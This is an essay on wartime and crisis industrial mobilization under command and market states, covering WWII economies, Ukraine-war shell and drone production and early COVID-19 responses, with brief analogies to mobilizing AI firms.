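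Stalin set out to prevent a repeat of the economic collapse Russia had suffered a generation earlier. Between the wars he forced the peasants onto collective farms, which gave the state control of the harvest. When Germany invaded in 1941, soldiers and war workers ate first and the peasants got whatever remained. Harrison calls collectivization a disaster for peacetime development, but it removed the weakness that had caused the earlier collapse. The state had also been arming for a decade, and by the late 1930s it was the biggest arms producer in the world.

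None of this required good planning during the emergency. Harrison describes Soviet administration early in the war as a "shambles" and finds that centralized control returned only after the war had turned in the Soviet Union's favor. He credits coercion, leadership and national feeling, as well as planning and rationing, with holding the economy together.

The Soviet economy only narrowly avoided collapse. In 1942 Soviet factories made about 24,400 tanks and self-propelled guns and German factories made 6,200, although the Soviet economy was only two-thirds the size of Germany's. But Soviet GDP had fallen by about a third since 1940 as the Germans overran territory where some 85 million people had lived before the war. That fall also makes the rise in military spending's share of GDP in the table look steeper than it was. If GDP had stayed at its 1940 level, military spending in 1942 would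 have been about 40 percent of it instead of 61. Non-military output, from bread to housing, shrank by roughly 70 percent, though there were also fewer people to supply.

In Harrison's view, the Soviet economy "became excessively mobilized and nearly collapsed", and judging by its size and income alone, the country should have lost the war in 1942. The army's morale also nearly failed that year. Output recovered in 1943 with help from Allied aid. A single case that could easily have ended in defeat is weak evidence that command works well in general, though it fits Sah and Stiglitz's suggestion that hierarchies tend to produce very good or very bad results.

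### Converting the American car industry

The United States had by far the largest car industry in the world, and before 1939 none of its carmakers produced military equipment. Army planners had surveyed 25,000 private plants and judged about 10,000 suitable for war work. In Wanek's account, their plans wrongly assumed that mobilization would begin on the day war was declared and that civilian plants could easily adapt.

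When Germany invaded France in May 1940, Roosevelt asked for 50,000 aircraft and revived an advisory commission from the First World War. He staffed it largely with business executives, including William Knudsen, the president of General Motors. Its members could persuade companies but not compel them. The carmakers had just come out of the Depression and sold 3.7 million cars in 1940. They had little reason to give up that business for contracts that required new tools and buildings and might end at any moment. They also used more steel, rubber and nickel than any other civilian industry.

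In April 1941 Knudsen, by then running a successor agency, proposed cutting car production by a fifth. The companies agreed to a version in which the three largest cut by 21.5 percent, middle-sized ones by 15 percent and small ones not at all. The baseline was a year of record production, so the companies lost few sales. A rival government agency thought this far too weak and announced a 50 percent cut without consulting Knudsen's staff. After the two agencies quarrelled, Knudsen ordered a mandatory cut of 43 percent for the year from August 1941.

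The attack on Pearl Harbor ended the bargaining. Congress gave the president broad war powers, and in January 1942 Roosevelt created the War Production Board. At its first meeting, the board decided to end passenger car production once the auto industry had filled its January quotas. By July, about 95 percent of the industry was working on defense. The board did not need to take over the companies, because once they could no longer build cars, they had to take defense contracts to stay in business.

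The government therefore spent some 20 months negotiating for compliance, then secured it within a few weeks once it had the authority and was at war. A party-state could presumably have avoided most of that delay, but it might still have struggled to get accurate information from firms. Estimates of how much of the industry's plant could switch to war work ranged from 15 to 50 percent, with the carmakers' own figures at the bottom. The undersecretary of war later testified that the companies had supplied inaccurate data. A Senate committee under Harry Truman observed that they changed their minds about convertibility only after they could no longer make cars. Wanek finds no direct evidence that they deliberately misled anyone. Still, firms that stood to lose by telling the truth gave the government poor information, even though they had no secret police to fear.

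By October 1941 the government had accepted the companies' view enough to plan 62 percent of their defense work for new plants, which the government paid for. The Defense Plant Corporation, a state financing body, built factories and leased them to private firms to run. Half of the $1.53 billion it spent on facilities for the War Department went to projects for carmakers. This relieved the companies of the main risk and let a market state get around a refusal to invest that it could not legally overrule.

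New factory buildings were useless without machine tools, the lathes, presses and drills that cut and shape metal. About 200 small firms made most of them, and these firms were afraid to expand in case orders dried up. Delivery took six months to a year. Manufacturers often ordered tools late, only after signing the main contract, and some hoarded tools that another plant needed. Ford had to design 8,128 new tools just to make aircraft engines. By late 1943, a Chrysler engine plant in Chicago still had only three-quarters of the 7,000 tools it required. The government bought tools for a common pool and handed them out as contracts came in, spending $1.36 billion on tool orders in 1942.

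Materials needed rationing as well. At first the government used priorities, which put holders of important contracts at the front of the queue for steel or copper. Priorities set the order of buyers but didn't ensure there was enough material for them all, so they lost their force when too many buyers held them. K. T. Keller, Chrysler's president, complained that the value of his priorities "melted away like snow on a hot day". The government tried having manufacturers submit their needs every quarter, but this proved too cumbersome. From 1943 the Controlled Materials Plan gave the armed services fixed quantities to divide among their contractors, so that total promises matched total supply. Wanek thinks this spared the car industry worse disruption. *The Paradox of Planning* raises doubts about the plan. The dates support those doubts, since the industry had almost finished switching to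 war work by mid-1942, before the plan took effect.

### From order to output at Willow Run

Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run in Michigan shows how long conversion took once a company had agreed. According to a published *Chronology* of the plant, the Army Air Corps sent Ford letters of intent for the B-24, a heavy bomber, in February 1941. Business Insider reports that a $480 million contract for 800 complete planes and 1,200 sets of parts followed in March. Ford broke ground in April and finished the first bomber in September 1942. The plant, which critics nicknamed "Will it Run", had assembled only 56 planes by the end of that year, according to Assembly Magazine.

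Constant design changes were one cause. Ford's methods depended on repeating the same design, but the military asked for 372 modifications to the original B-24, which took Ford about 48,000 hours of engineering and 290,000 hours of retooling. Ford eventually built planes in fixed batches and held changes for the next batch.

Housing was another cause, because the plant needed tens of thousands of workers in a place with nowhere for them to live. In May 1942 federal officials announced a permanent town of 6,000 homes. They cut the plan to 2,500 in August, two days after state police had evicted workers who were camping near the plant in filthy conditions. In October they switched to temporary housing at the request of the autoworkers' union. The first dormitories opened in February 1943.

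In August 1943 the air force was still confronting Ford about missed schedules. Production peaked in the spring of 1944, when the plant finished about one bomber an hour, according to The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*. By then Ford had passed some of the work to other manufacturers, and employment was falling from its June 1943 peak of 42,506. The plant produced 8,685 bombers in all, including those it shipped as kits.

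Aircraft output peaked about 46 months after Roosevelt's call for planes. The government and Ford took the first nine months to decide what to do and reach an agreement. Building the plant and its first plane took another 19, and learning to build planes in volume took the last 18. Instant obedience could have saved at most nine months, about a fifth of the total. A more forceful government might have saved more by freezing the design or settling the housing dispute, though those delays came as much from the government's own indecision as from Ford's resistance. Willow Run was also an extreme case because it was an enormous new plant for a product Ford had never made, whereas carmakers could build trucks and jeeps in their existing plants.

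### Unbalanced production and falling productivity

The American government was slow to ask for weapons, but soon asked for more than the economy could sustain. A study in late 1941 estimated that the economy could sustain at most $40–45 billion of military spending a year. Roosevelt's targets for 1942 implied $50–55 billion. For 1943 the armed services asked for $110 billion, and the War Production Board had to argue them down to about $80 billion.

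Excessive targets waste materials because factories take whatever they can get, and some parts of a weapon then arrive without the others. In March 1942, US Army officers warned the board responsible for munitions that the country would end up with "guns without gun sights, tanks without guns, planes without bomb sights". They also expected new plants to stand idle for lack of materials and finished planes to be stranded for lack of merchant ships to carry them. Harrison compares this warning with one from Germany's interior minister in 1917, who complained of half-finished munitions factories with no coal or workers. Elected civilians ran the American war economy and generals dominated the German one, but both made much the same mistake. It helped to wreck Germany's economy, while Harrison calls it "a minor detriment" in the United States, which was rich enough to waste a good deal and still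 outproduce everyone.

*The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (Field 2023) estimates that total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labor and capital used, fell by 3.7 percent a year in American manufacturing from 1941 to 1944. By 1944, the same workers and machines produced about 11 percent less than in 1941. Field blames the sudden change in what factories made, the bad habits that come with shortages, and the loss of supplies such as natural rubber. This contradicts the popular story that the war made American industry more efficient because firms learned by mass-producing weapons. Plants such as Willow Run did become more efficient this way, but disruption outweighed those gains across manufacturing as a whole.

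Some of the fall would have happened under any government. Rockoff (2025), in *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*, repeats Field's comparison with Ford's change from the Model T to the Model A in 1927, when retooling cut output from about 1.55 million cars to 400,000. Rockoff concludes that converting the U.S. economy took hard work and a lot of money, and was not a miracle. Unemployment was also still 10.9 percent in May 1940, so the government could put idle people to work before it had to take many from other work.

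### The German "armament miracle"

For decades historians attributed a sudden surge in German arms production to tighter control. Albert Speer became armaments minister in February 1942, and by July 1944 the official index of arms production had more than tripled, despite Allied bombing. Historians credited his ministry with reducing the number of weapon types, limiting design changes, dropping cosmetic finishing work and making firms share their know-how. In May 1942 the government also ordered a general move to fixed-price contracts. In 1946 the economist Nicholas Kaldor called Speer's administration the German war economy's "single great success".

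Budraß, Scherner and Streb (2005), in *Demystifying the German "armament miracle" during World War II*, tested this against the yearly audits of seven aircraft firms, which together made up about half of the industry. A state-owned accounting company did the audits, recording each firm's costs, prices and workers. Aircraft accounted for about 40 percent of German arms production.

Budraß and colleagues point out that Speer's index makes his record look better than it was. His staff started it in January and February 1942, when output was unusually low, and included weapons from occupied countries and older aircraft that had only been repaired. The audits show that productivity grew fastest before Speer took office. Value added per production worker rose by 17.3 percent in both 1938 and 1939, by 9.2 percent in 1940 and by 6 percent in 1941. In 1942 and 1943 it rose by less than 4 percent a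 year.

The important decisions had come earlier. Until 1937, aircraft firms worked under cost-plus contracts, which repaid their costs and added a percentage as profit, so a firm earned more by spending more. The aviation ministry then switched to fixing a price in advance for each batch. A firm that built the batch for less could keep the difference, up to a limit, and the ministry then inspected its books and lowered the price for later batches. In 1938 the ministry made the firms concentrate on a few aircraft types, above all the Ju 88 bomber. The firms learned from the long production runs, and at three of them the average working time per Ju 88 fell from 100,000 hours in October 1939 to about 15,300 in August 1941.

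Workers can't have done most of the learning, because they did not stay long enough. Junkers, the largest firm, lost between a fifth and a third of its employees every year. Budraß and colleagues conclude that managers learned how to organize the work, for example by introducing assembly lines, so that new people could do it quickly. Firms also got bigger. Their production workforce grew by about a quarter each year before 1941, and later they relied increasingly on forced laborers. At one Heinkel plant, concentration camp prisoners made up 11 percent of production workers in September 1942 and 53 percent in March 1944.

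When the ministry used its power to give sudden orders, it often did harm. It moved the same Heinkel plant from whole bombers to wings, then to a different bomber, then to a fighter. Heinkel was the only firm of the seven whose productivity kept falling. In 1943 the ministry told Henschel, one of the best performers, to prepare for a new heavy fighter, then cancelled the order when the plant was almost ready.

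The older view still has some merit, because Speer probably inherited a boom but may have prolonged it. Aircraft are a poor test of his influence, since the aviation ministry limited his involvement until March 1944, and Budraß and colleagues say that other industries need the same study before anyone can generalize. German tank production, over which Speer had more control, rose from about 3,800 in 1941 to 18,300 in 1944. Harrison also finds substantial gains when German industry began to adopt mass production in 1942 and 1943. The fall in hours per bomber may partly reflect work that firms handed to suppliers. *Fixed‐price contracts, learning, and outsourcing* (Budrass, Scherner and Streb, 2010) gives outsourcing a larger role than their earlier account did, but still argues that growth was continuous.

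The German dictatorship could seize any factory it liked, yet it used ordinary contracts and got cheaper bombers by letting private firms keep some of the savings. The firms also knew more than the ministry, which kept underestimating how far costs could fall, and Junkers may have held back improvements until just after a price cut. The United States moved the other way, often offering to repay a carmaker's costs plus a fixed fee. This gave firms little reason to economize, but it got them to start on weapons whose designs kept changing. Under either kind of government, fixed prices worked better for known products and cost repayment for uncertain ones.

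### What regime type explains

The economic commentator Duncan Weldon argues in *Why liberal democracies win total wars* (Engelsberg Ideas) that civilian, democratic governments were better at balancing the army's needs against everyone else's. His best evidence comes from the First World War, when Germany's generals took over the economy and gave civilian needs much lower priority. The argument is plausible, but it is hard to separate the effects of democracy from those of wealth. Britain could feed its people partly because it was rich, with good transport and competent administration, and because it could import from North America while its navy blockaded Germany.

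Harrison finds that politics explains little more once he accounts for wealth, distance from the fighting and the Soviet command system. In his regressions, "command" refers only to the Soviet Union. His lecture concludes that it helped to start a twentieth-century war with either a wealthy free-market economy or totalitarian control and indifference to the suffering of one's own people, and that "nothing in between made much difference." Germany, Italy and Japan were all authoritarian, but none mobilized faster than its income would suggest, which counts against any general authoritarian advantage. The Soviet Union differed in having a particular means of control over food, which had taken more than a decade and enormous suffering to build.

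Michael Mann claims that "despotically weak" Britain mobilized more fully than Nazi Germany or the Soviet Union. The figures support this only for manpower, and only against the Soviet Union. At the peak, Britain had put about 11 percent of its prewar population into uniform, compared with about 7 percent in the Soviet Union and 13 percent in Germany. Both dictatorships eventually spent a larger share of national income on war than Britain did. Mann's claim fits the evidence on speed better, since Britain's spending rose faster than Germany's after 1939.

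Regime type probably mattered most for when mobilization began. American voters and legislators did not want to arm, and American companies could decline to convert to war production until the country was at war. Together, these delayed American mobilization by most of two years. The United States could wait that long because the fighting was far away and other countries were doing it.

### Car plants and AI firms

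The slow stages of mobilizing an AI firm would differ from those of mobilizing a wartime carmaker. At Willow Run, reaching agreement took at most a fifth of the time, and construction and learning took the rest. A frontier lab's chips need little retooling, so a government facing a crisis like the attack on water utilities might redirect them within days. Bargaining would then make up a much larger share of the delay, so a party-state's ability to skip it should matter more with AI than it did with bombers, provided the lab already has the chips and a suitable model.

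A long AI race looks more like war production in 1941. More compute requires new data centers and power supplies, as well as chips from a few manufacturers who, like the toolmakers, cannot expand quickly. Money and access to suppliers would therefore matter more than the power to give orders. Either kind of state could use the American solution of paying for the plant and leasing it to a private operator.

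The comparison between war factories and AI labs is weakest on staffing. Junkers could lose a third of its workforce in a year and still build bombers faster, because the knowledge lay in how the plant was organized, and foreign civilians, who made up more than a third of its employees by September 1943, could fill the gaps. An AI lab that lost a third of its researchers would probably not get faster. War factories also mostly produced existing designs, so they are a better guide to deploying a finished model than to inventing the next one. The Manhattan Project is a closer precedent for inventing new models than the Willow Run bomber plant.

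## Russia, Ukraine and the West since 2022

Artillery shells and small drones have both shaped the war in Ukraine since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Making shells is closer to a crisis with a known solution, because an army needs millions of them but their designs have changed little in decades. Making drones is closer to a race, because an army also needs huge numbers of them, but a drone that works in spring may be useless by autumn if the enemy has learned to jam it.

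Russia is an authoritarian state that owns much of its arms industry, though its ruling party has less reach inside firms than China's does. Ukraine is a democracy fighting for survival. The United States and the EU countries are richer democracies that armed Ukraine without going to war with Russia.

### Shell production by year

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, all heavy ammunition | 1.0 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 7.0 | – |
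| Russia, howitzer shells only | – | 2.0 | – | 3.4 | – |
| United States, 155 mm shells | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| EU, 155 mm shells | about 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 2.0 | over 2.0 |

*Millions of rounds a year. The Russian figures are estimates. The American ones are monthly rates multiplied by 12. The European ones are mostly estimates of capacity, which may exceed output, and the 2025 figure was a forecast.*

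The top row comes from the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Russia expands large-calibre ammunition production and stockpiles for potential future conflicts* (2026). It includes mortar rounds, rockets and tank shells, so it is a poor match for Western figures that count only the 155 mm shell, NATO's standard howitzer round. *Is Russia producing a year's worth of NATO ammunition in three months?* (Jones, 2025) examines NATO secretary general Mark Rutte's claim that Russia could make four times as much ammunition as the whole alliance. For howitzer shells alone, the table suggests Russia made about twice as many as the United States and the EU together in 2023, and about 1.4 times as many in 2025. The 2023 figure for Russia is a Ukrainian intelligence estimate that may include refurbished shells, as FDD's Long War Journal (2024) points out.

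Russia's growth rate is even less certain. The Estonian service puts output at 400,000 rounds in 2021, which implies a seventeenfold rise by 2025. An analyst at the Jamestown Foundation estimates that in the late 2010s Russia was already making 1.1 million shells a year and repairing another 570,000. From that starting point, output would have only quadrupled by 2025. Zayakin (*Explosive growth*, 2026) used railway freight records to estimate that Russian production of explosives had tripled since before the war. This fits the lower growth rate better, though explosives also go into bombs and missiles.

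Western governments missed their targets for artillery shell production. In early 2024 the US Army aimed to produce 60,000 shells a month by that October, 75,000 by April 2025 and 100,000 by October 2025, according to The Defense Post's *US Army Q4 Plan to Produce 100,000 Artillery Shells Delayed*. Minadeo reported in *Army's 155mm production rate stalls* (2025) that the rate stayed at 40,000 for nearly a year, and the Pentagon's inspector general reported a rate of 36,000 in March 2026.

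In March 2023 the EU promised Ukraine a million shells within a year, but it sent little more than half of them. The European Commission claimed that European factories could make a million shells a year by January 2024. RFE/RL's *EU Shell-Production Capacity, Supplies To Ukraine Fall Far Short Of Promises* cites an internal document from that month in which the German arms maker Rheinmetall put Western Europe's capacity at 550,000. The Commission stood by its numbers, which it had drawn from governments and industry. Reporters could at least expose the discrepancy, whereas Russia's statistics agency does not openly publish data on arms output, according to *Military Production in Russia Before and After the Start of the War* (2024).

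In February 2026 the EU's defense commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, told Interfax-Ukraine that Europe was making more than two million shells a year (*Europe actively scales up 155mm shell production, continues supplies to Ukraine*, 2026). If so, production had more than tripled in about 20 months. This is possible, since several big investments were due to finish in that period, but the earlier official figures are a reason for caution.

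### Why Russian output rose first

The Estonian service attributes most of the growth in 2022 and 2023 to Russia bringing idle factories back into use, and the later growth to heavy investment. Russia had decided long before the emergency to keep spare plants, which is expensive to do for decades. Western officials underestimated how much this capacity would help. In July 2023 the head of Britain's armed forces said Russia could make a million shells a year at best.

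The Russian state also had little trouble getting suppliers to comply. Western arms companies said they could not build new production lines without long contracts, while Russian plants expanded on contracts of two years at most, paid largely on credit, according to procurement documents in Militarnyi's *Secrets of the "State Defense Order"*. An older type of 152 mm shell cost the Russian state about €1,050, while a Western 155 mm round cost €3,000 to €5,000. State-owned suppliers accepted prices that a private company would have refused and that left them dependent on subsidies.

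For much of the first two years, European governments and companies waited for each other to commit. Mykola Byelyeskov, a Ukrainian defense analyst, told RFE/RL that producers wanted money before they expanded and governments wanted to see capacity before they paid. Germany made that commitment to Rheinmetall in June 2024, 28 months after the invasion, with an €8.5 billion agreement for more than two million shells by 2030. Nammo, a state-owned Nordic company, was meanwhile planning to triple production at its Finnish plant, although it had no orders for the extra shells. Governments also did little to redirect existing output. As much as 40 percent of European production went to customers outside the EU while Ukraine was running short, according to a spokesperson for the bloc's foreign affairs chief.

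Money could not quickly end the shortage of explosives. VSquare describes a state-owned factory in Bydgoszcz, Poland, as the last TNT plant in Europe or North America. In 2024 the Czech producer Explosia expected that doubling its gunpowder output would take until 2026 or 2027. Russia had a similar problem, since just one plant makes the acid mixture that much of its explosives industry needs. Russia covered part of the gap with five to seven million rounds from North Korea and Iran. By Ukrainian estimates, about half of the ammunition that Russian guns fired in Ukraine in the second half of 2025 was North Korean.

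American politics caused a different delay when Congress held up a $61 billion aid package for six months, and Ukraine ran badly short of ammunition in the spring of 2024. But the worst American production failure was at a factory that already had its funding. *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts* (Altman, 2026) describes the inspector general's findings on a General Dynamics plant in Mesquite, Texas. The army issued the order in November 2022 and the plant opened in May 2024, but by March 2026 it had made no acceptable shell bodies.

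The army had given General Dynamics the work without inviting other bids, and had let it adapt machinery built for an older shell because that was available and looked faster than ordering new equipment. The plant was supposed to supply 30,000 shell bodies a month, almost half of the gap between actual output and the 100,000 target. The army expects to have the capacity to fill and assemble 140,000 shells a month by December 2027, but the three other plants that make the metal bodies can supply only 71,000, the same kind of imbalance that American officers warned about in 1942.

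*Winning the Industrial War* (Danylyuk and Watling, 2025) compares how Russia, Europe and Ukraine expanded arms production. Russia outproduced Europe with a much smaller economy, according to the summary of the paper in Euromaidan Press' *RUSI* (2025). Baltic Sentinel's *British Analysts* reports that Russian industry met its production targets despite corruption. This is good evidence that a command system can deliver a simple, familiar product quickly, at least if it already has the plants.

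### How Ukraine shortens the path from idea to use

Ukraine had a handful of drone makers before the invasion. By 2025 its officials counted about 500, many of them small workshops. A crew that loses drones to jamming can send the maker a video the same day. An engineer changes the radio frequency, the antenna or the control software, and the crew tries the new version on its next missions. If that fails too, the unit can buy from another maker. Under ordinary military purchasing, staff officers would first write a requirement, hold a competition and test the winner, and by then the enemy might have changed its jammers.

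Ukraine's government created Brave1 in April 2023 to speed up the development of military technology. The state office gives developers grants, military advice and access to testing grounds. In 2025 it opened an online market where military units choose their own equipment and can spend points they earn for strikes confirmed on video. From early 2025 the defense ministry also sent brigades about 2.5 billion hryvnias (some $60 million) a month to buy drones directly.

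This is close to what Sah and Stiglitz call a polyarchy, because one brigade can buy a design that another rejects. The points system also makes false reporting harder, since a commander needs footage to claim a hit. But it gives crews a reason to chase targets that score well over ones that matter more. Hundreds of models also need different parts, batteries and training, and small workshops pay more for components than a large buyer would.

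Ukraine's system has still produced many drones. Its defense ministry said it bought more than 1.5 million small attack drones in 2024 and planned to buy about 4.5 million in 2025. Vladimir Putin said Russia made more than 1.5 million drones of all types in 2024. These official claims cover different things, but they don't suggest that having many small firms limited Ukraine's output.

### Where Russia copied and scaled faster

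Russia has done best with designs it could standardize and mass-produce. It began firing Iranian Shahed drones at Ukrainian cities in autumn 2022, and in 2023 it started building its own version at an industrial zone in Tatarstan. Ukrainian military intelligence estimates that Russia was making 10,000 drones a month by October 2026, according to NV's *Russia's missile stockpile steady at pre-autumn levels despite wave of strikes* (2026). The same agency put Russia's drone order for the year at more than 100,000 and called it a systematic attempt to exhaust Ukraine's air defenses, according to Katola's *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them* (2026).

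Russia was slower to organize small drones at the front, where volunteers supplied much of what the official system did not. In September 2024 two well-known Russian drone operators died in an infantry assault after their commander had broken up their unit. One of them had left a video accusing the commander of lying to superiors. Russian war bloggers protested, and the defense minister ordered an inquiry. This single case is consistent with the argument that hierarchies are slow to pass bad news upward.

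By then, the defense ministry had begun to build specialist units. In August 2024 it set up Rubicon, a well-equipped center that combines experienced crews with developers and analysts. Its task was to hunt Ukrainian supply vehicles and drone crews. Russia later extended this model across its army. According to ComplexDiscovery (2026), the Estonian service's 2026 assessment says Russia was setting up nearly 190 unmanned-systems battalions.

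Both Russia and Ukraine adopted fiber-optic drones, but Russia led by roughly half a year to a year. The drone unwinds a thin glass cable behind it, often 10 kilometers or more, and the pilot steers through the cable, so radio jamming has no effect. Ukrainian specialists examined a captured Russian example in March 2024. By that August, after Ukrainian troops crossed into the Kursk region, Russian crews were using them there regularly. Early in 2025, Russia's Rubicon unit used them to attack the road that supplied the Ukrainian force in Kursk. Ukrainian firms were demonstrating their own versions by the winter of 2024–25 and built them in quantity during 2025.

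The best-known Russian model came from a small development center in Veliky Novgorod rather than a big state arms company. The state contributed by giving a promising product to its best crews. Meanwhile, many Ukrainian developers were working on a different answer to jamming, software that uses the drone's camera to keep it on a chosen target after the radio link fails. The cable adds weight and can snag, while the software can lose its target, so each army ended up using both.

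### The technology workers who left Russia

Russia was much worse at keeping programmers than at building drones. The government tried to keep IT workers with tax breaks, cheap mortgages and deferment from the draft, but in September 2022 it called up 300,000 reservists. The call-up set off another wave of departures, even though the defense ministry exempted many IT workers. That December the digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, told parliament that about 100,000 IT specialists were abroad, roughly a tenth of the industry's workforce, though he said most still worked for Russian companies.

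Yandex, which runs Russia's leading search engine, was the country's most prominent AI company. It sold its news service to a state-linked rival in 2022, after wartime censorship made independent news dangerous to distribute. Its founder, Arkady Volozh, publicly condemned the invasion in 2023. In July 2024 Yandex's Dutch parent sold the Russian business to Russian investors for about $5.4 billion, under rules that required a discount of at least half. The parent kept some foreign businesses and about 1,300 employees, renamed itself Nebius and began renting out computing power for AI. In September 2025 it signed a $17.4 billion contract with Microsoft.

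Yandex survived, released a language model in 2023, and still dominates Russian search. The Kremlin brought the company under domestic ownership but could not bring back the staff who had left. Their departure only partly explains why no Russian developer is near the frontier, because sanctions also cut Russian companies off from the best chips.

Ukraine, though a democracy, used more coercion than Russia to stop people from leaving, which partly explains why it kept more of its engineers. In February 2022 it barred most men aged 18 to 60 from leaving the country, while Russia never closed its borders to working-age men in general.

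### War, aid and regime type

Ukraine has governed under martial law since the first day of the invasion and has postponed elections, so its speed with drones can't be credited to liberal-market institutions alone. The threat of defeat gave officials a reason to drop peacetime rules and engineers a reason to work for the army. Western governments faced no such threat. Their slow start in producing shells resembles the American one in 1940 and may have had more to do with being at peace than with being democratic. Separating the two effects would require a comparison with an authoritarian state that was equally rich and safe.

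The threat did not speed up everything. Ukraine had to start mass production of Soviet-caliber shells from nothing, and in 2024 its minister for strategic industries said it would never make as many as its army needed. By November 2026 Ukrainian factories supplied more than half of the shells the country's forces used, according to a Rheinmetall executive in Militarnyi's *Domestic Production Supplies Over 50% of Ukraine’s Artillery Shells* (2026). GAU's *Rheinmetall’s planned 155 mm factory in Ukraine faces shutdown* (2026) reports that the company's planned shell factory in Ukraine faced closure after more than two and a half years without producing a shell. The same month, Rheinmetall cut its planned output from 1.5 million shells a year to about one million, according to Großwald's *Signal No. 199 · Rheinmetall’s shell plan* (2026).

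Foreign help also complicates the comparison. Western money and weapons kept Ukraine fighting while its drone industry grew, and Russia relied on North Korean shells and an Iranian drone design. Ukraine and Russia both bought drone components from China. Sanctions made machine tools and chips harder for Russia to get, so a similar state with open access to suppliers could probably do more than Russia has.

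Ukraine's approach also depends on drones being cheap. A small attack drone costs a few hundred dollars, so an army can afford to try many designs that fail. A government could use the same method to adapt finished AI models, with many teams testing versions on real users at once. Training a new frontier model takes far more compute, and only a few companies can attempt it, so a mistake there would be more like the one the US Army made in Texas.

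## Masks, vaccines and tracing apps in the COVID-19 pandemic

The COVID-19 pandemic allows a closer comparison than the war in Ukraine because party-states and democracies faced the same virus within weeks of each other and wanted many of the same things from private firms. China and the United States both turned to carmakers for medical equipment and backed several vaccines at once. Governments also asked software companies to help trace infections, which is the nearest parallel to mobilizing an AI firm because the companies had to write and distribute code rather than retool a factory.

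### Three weeks in Wuhan

On December 27, 2019, doctors at several Wuhan hospitals reported unexplained pneumonia to local disease-control centers, and a laboratory in Guangzhou found a new coronavirus in one patient's sample. Two days later, another hospital reported seven cases. Three of the patients were from one family with no known link to the seafood market that officials suspected as the source, which was an early hint that the virus might pass between people. These dates come from Oxford University Press' *A chronology of the COVID-19 outbreak in Wuhan, China* (2024), which draws on a book by the political scientist Dali Yang.

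On December 30, city health officials asked hospitals for more reports but demanded secrecy. The head of China's national disease-control center learned of the outbreak from social media that evening and sent a team, and the city announced 27 cases the next day. So far the response had been quick. But on January 1, police announced that they had punished eight "rumormongers" for linking the outbreak to SARS, a coronavirus that had killed hundreds in 2003. National television reported the punishments the next day. A national health official also told the Wuhan Institute of Virology not to release its findings.

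For almost two weeks from January 5, the national center registered no new cases, although hundreds of patients were appearing in hospitals in Wuhan and across the country. An Associated Press investigation based on internal documents, *China didn’t warn public of likely coronavirus pandemic for 6 key days* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2020), explains why. Hospital staff had to go through supervisors before reporting higher up, and officials would confirm a case only after a laboratory in Beijing had sequenced the sample. Expert teams from Beijing looked for patients who had visited the market, so they missed people who had caught the virus from other people.

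After SARS, China built an online system for hospitals to report diseases directly to Beijing. On January 9, a Wuhan hospital used it to submit two cases. The system confirmed the submission, but the cases then disappeared from it. In Mann's terms, China had the infrastructural power to learn of an outbreak within hours, but officials used their power over doctors to slow the news.

Officials in Beijing changed their approach after Thailand confirmed a case on January 13. The next day, the health minister told provincial officials in a confidential teleconference that the outbreak was "likely to develop into a major public health event". On January 15, the government sent the provinces 63 pages of secret instructions and told them to act within five hours. It waited until January 20 to tell the public that the virus spread between people. By then, more than 3,000 people had caught it.

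Fear explains at least part of the delay. In *Wuhan*, Yang blames a preoccupation with control that produced an "organized silence" about the disease. The Associated Press could not establish whether local officials had failed to report cases or national officials had failed to record them. Some of the mistakes were honest ones about an unfamiliar disease. Ray Yip, a former head of the American disease-control office in China, thought the last six days were "not an unreasonable delay", because officials were already preparing in private.

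Once China's leadership decided to act, it moved very fast. It closed off Wuhan, a city of about 11 million, less than three days after the public warning, though about 500,000 people left in the hours between the announcement of the closure and its start. By February 5 the city had turned a convention center and a sports stadium into hospitals with 2,400 beds. China eventually sent more than 44,000 health workers to the province.

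### Three weeks in Washington

The United States lost about as much time in February, even though it already knew about the virus. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized a test from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on February 4, one day after receiving the complete application. The CDC sent the test to 115 laboratories, and within days many of them found that it did not work.

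The FDA assumed that dozens of public laboratories were testing anyway, but learned from the media that they were not, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022). When the FDA asked the CDC on February 21, it found that only seven laboratories were using the test. The CDC insisted that seven were enough.

Other laboratories could have made their own tests, but the emergency declaration had tightened the rules for doing so. Health officials in Florida also believed they would lose federal funding if they tried. "We sat on our hands", one of them recalled in *Preparing for the next pandemic*, a study of the state's response. On February 24 the laboratories' association appealed to the FDA. Five days later the agency let qualified laboratories start testing before it had reviewed their tests, and 245 had done so by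 May 11. Manufacturers working under the CDC's authorization also released more than a million tests in the first week of March.

The FDA took about three weeks to change the rule after the first complaints, and Chinese officials took about three weeks to warn the public after the first hospital reports. The delays had different causes. The American laboratories had nothing to fear from complaining, but the FDA normally dealt with the developers of tests, not the people using them. The CDC also had weak quality controls. BuzzFeed News' *The CDC Blames Contamination And Design Flaws* describes a later study by the CDC itself that found contamination in one component of the test and a design flaw in another.

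South Korea, also a democracy, did much better than the United States at testing. On January 27, when the country had four known cases, health officials called representatives of more than 20 medical companies to a meeting at Seoul's main train station and promised swift approval for a working test. They approved the first on February 4, the same day that the FDA authorized the CDC's. By mid-March South Korea had tested more than 290,000 people, while American laboratories had run about 60,000 tests, according to a Reuters report in The Japan Times (2020). Relative to population, South Korea's figure was about 30 times as high.

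South Korean officials had prepared because an outbreak of another coronavirus, MERS, had killed 38 people there in 2015. They also let several firms develop tests at once and checked the tests' accuracy afterwards, whereas the United States relied on one laboratory and one approver. The American approach had the weakness that hierarchies have in Sah and Stiglitz's model, even though the United States is a market state.

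### How China made 116 million masks a day

At the start of February 2020, Chinese factories were making about 10 million masks a day, roughly half their capacity, because many workers were away for the Lunar New Year. Officials began phoning companies. Seow (2020) reports in *As China needs virus masks, phone and diaper makers fill void* that New Yifa, a diaper maker in Fujian province, converted a production line in just over two days. The line could make up to 600,000 masks a day from materials the company already used.

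The electric carmaker BYD needed more than ten days to build its first mask line. By late March it was making 10 million masks a day, according to Song's *EV maker BYD’s daily output of face masks reaches 10 million units*. Nearly 3,000 companies began making masks for the first time, including the iPhone assembler Foxconn and the state oil company Sinopec.

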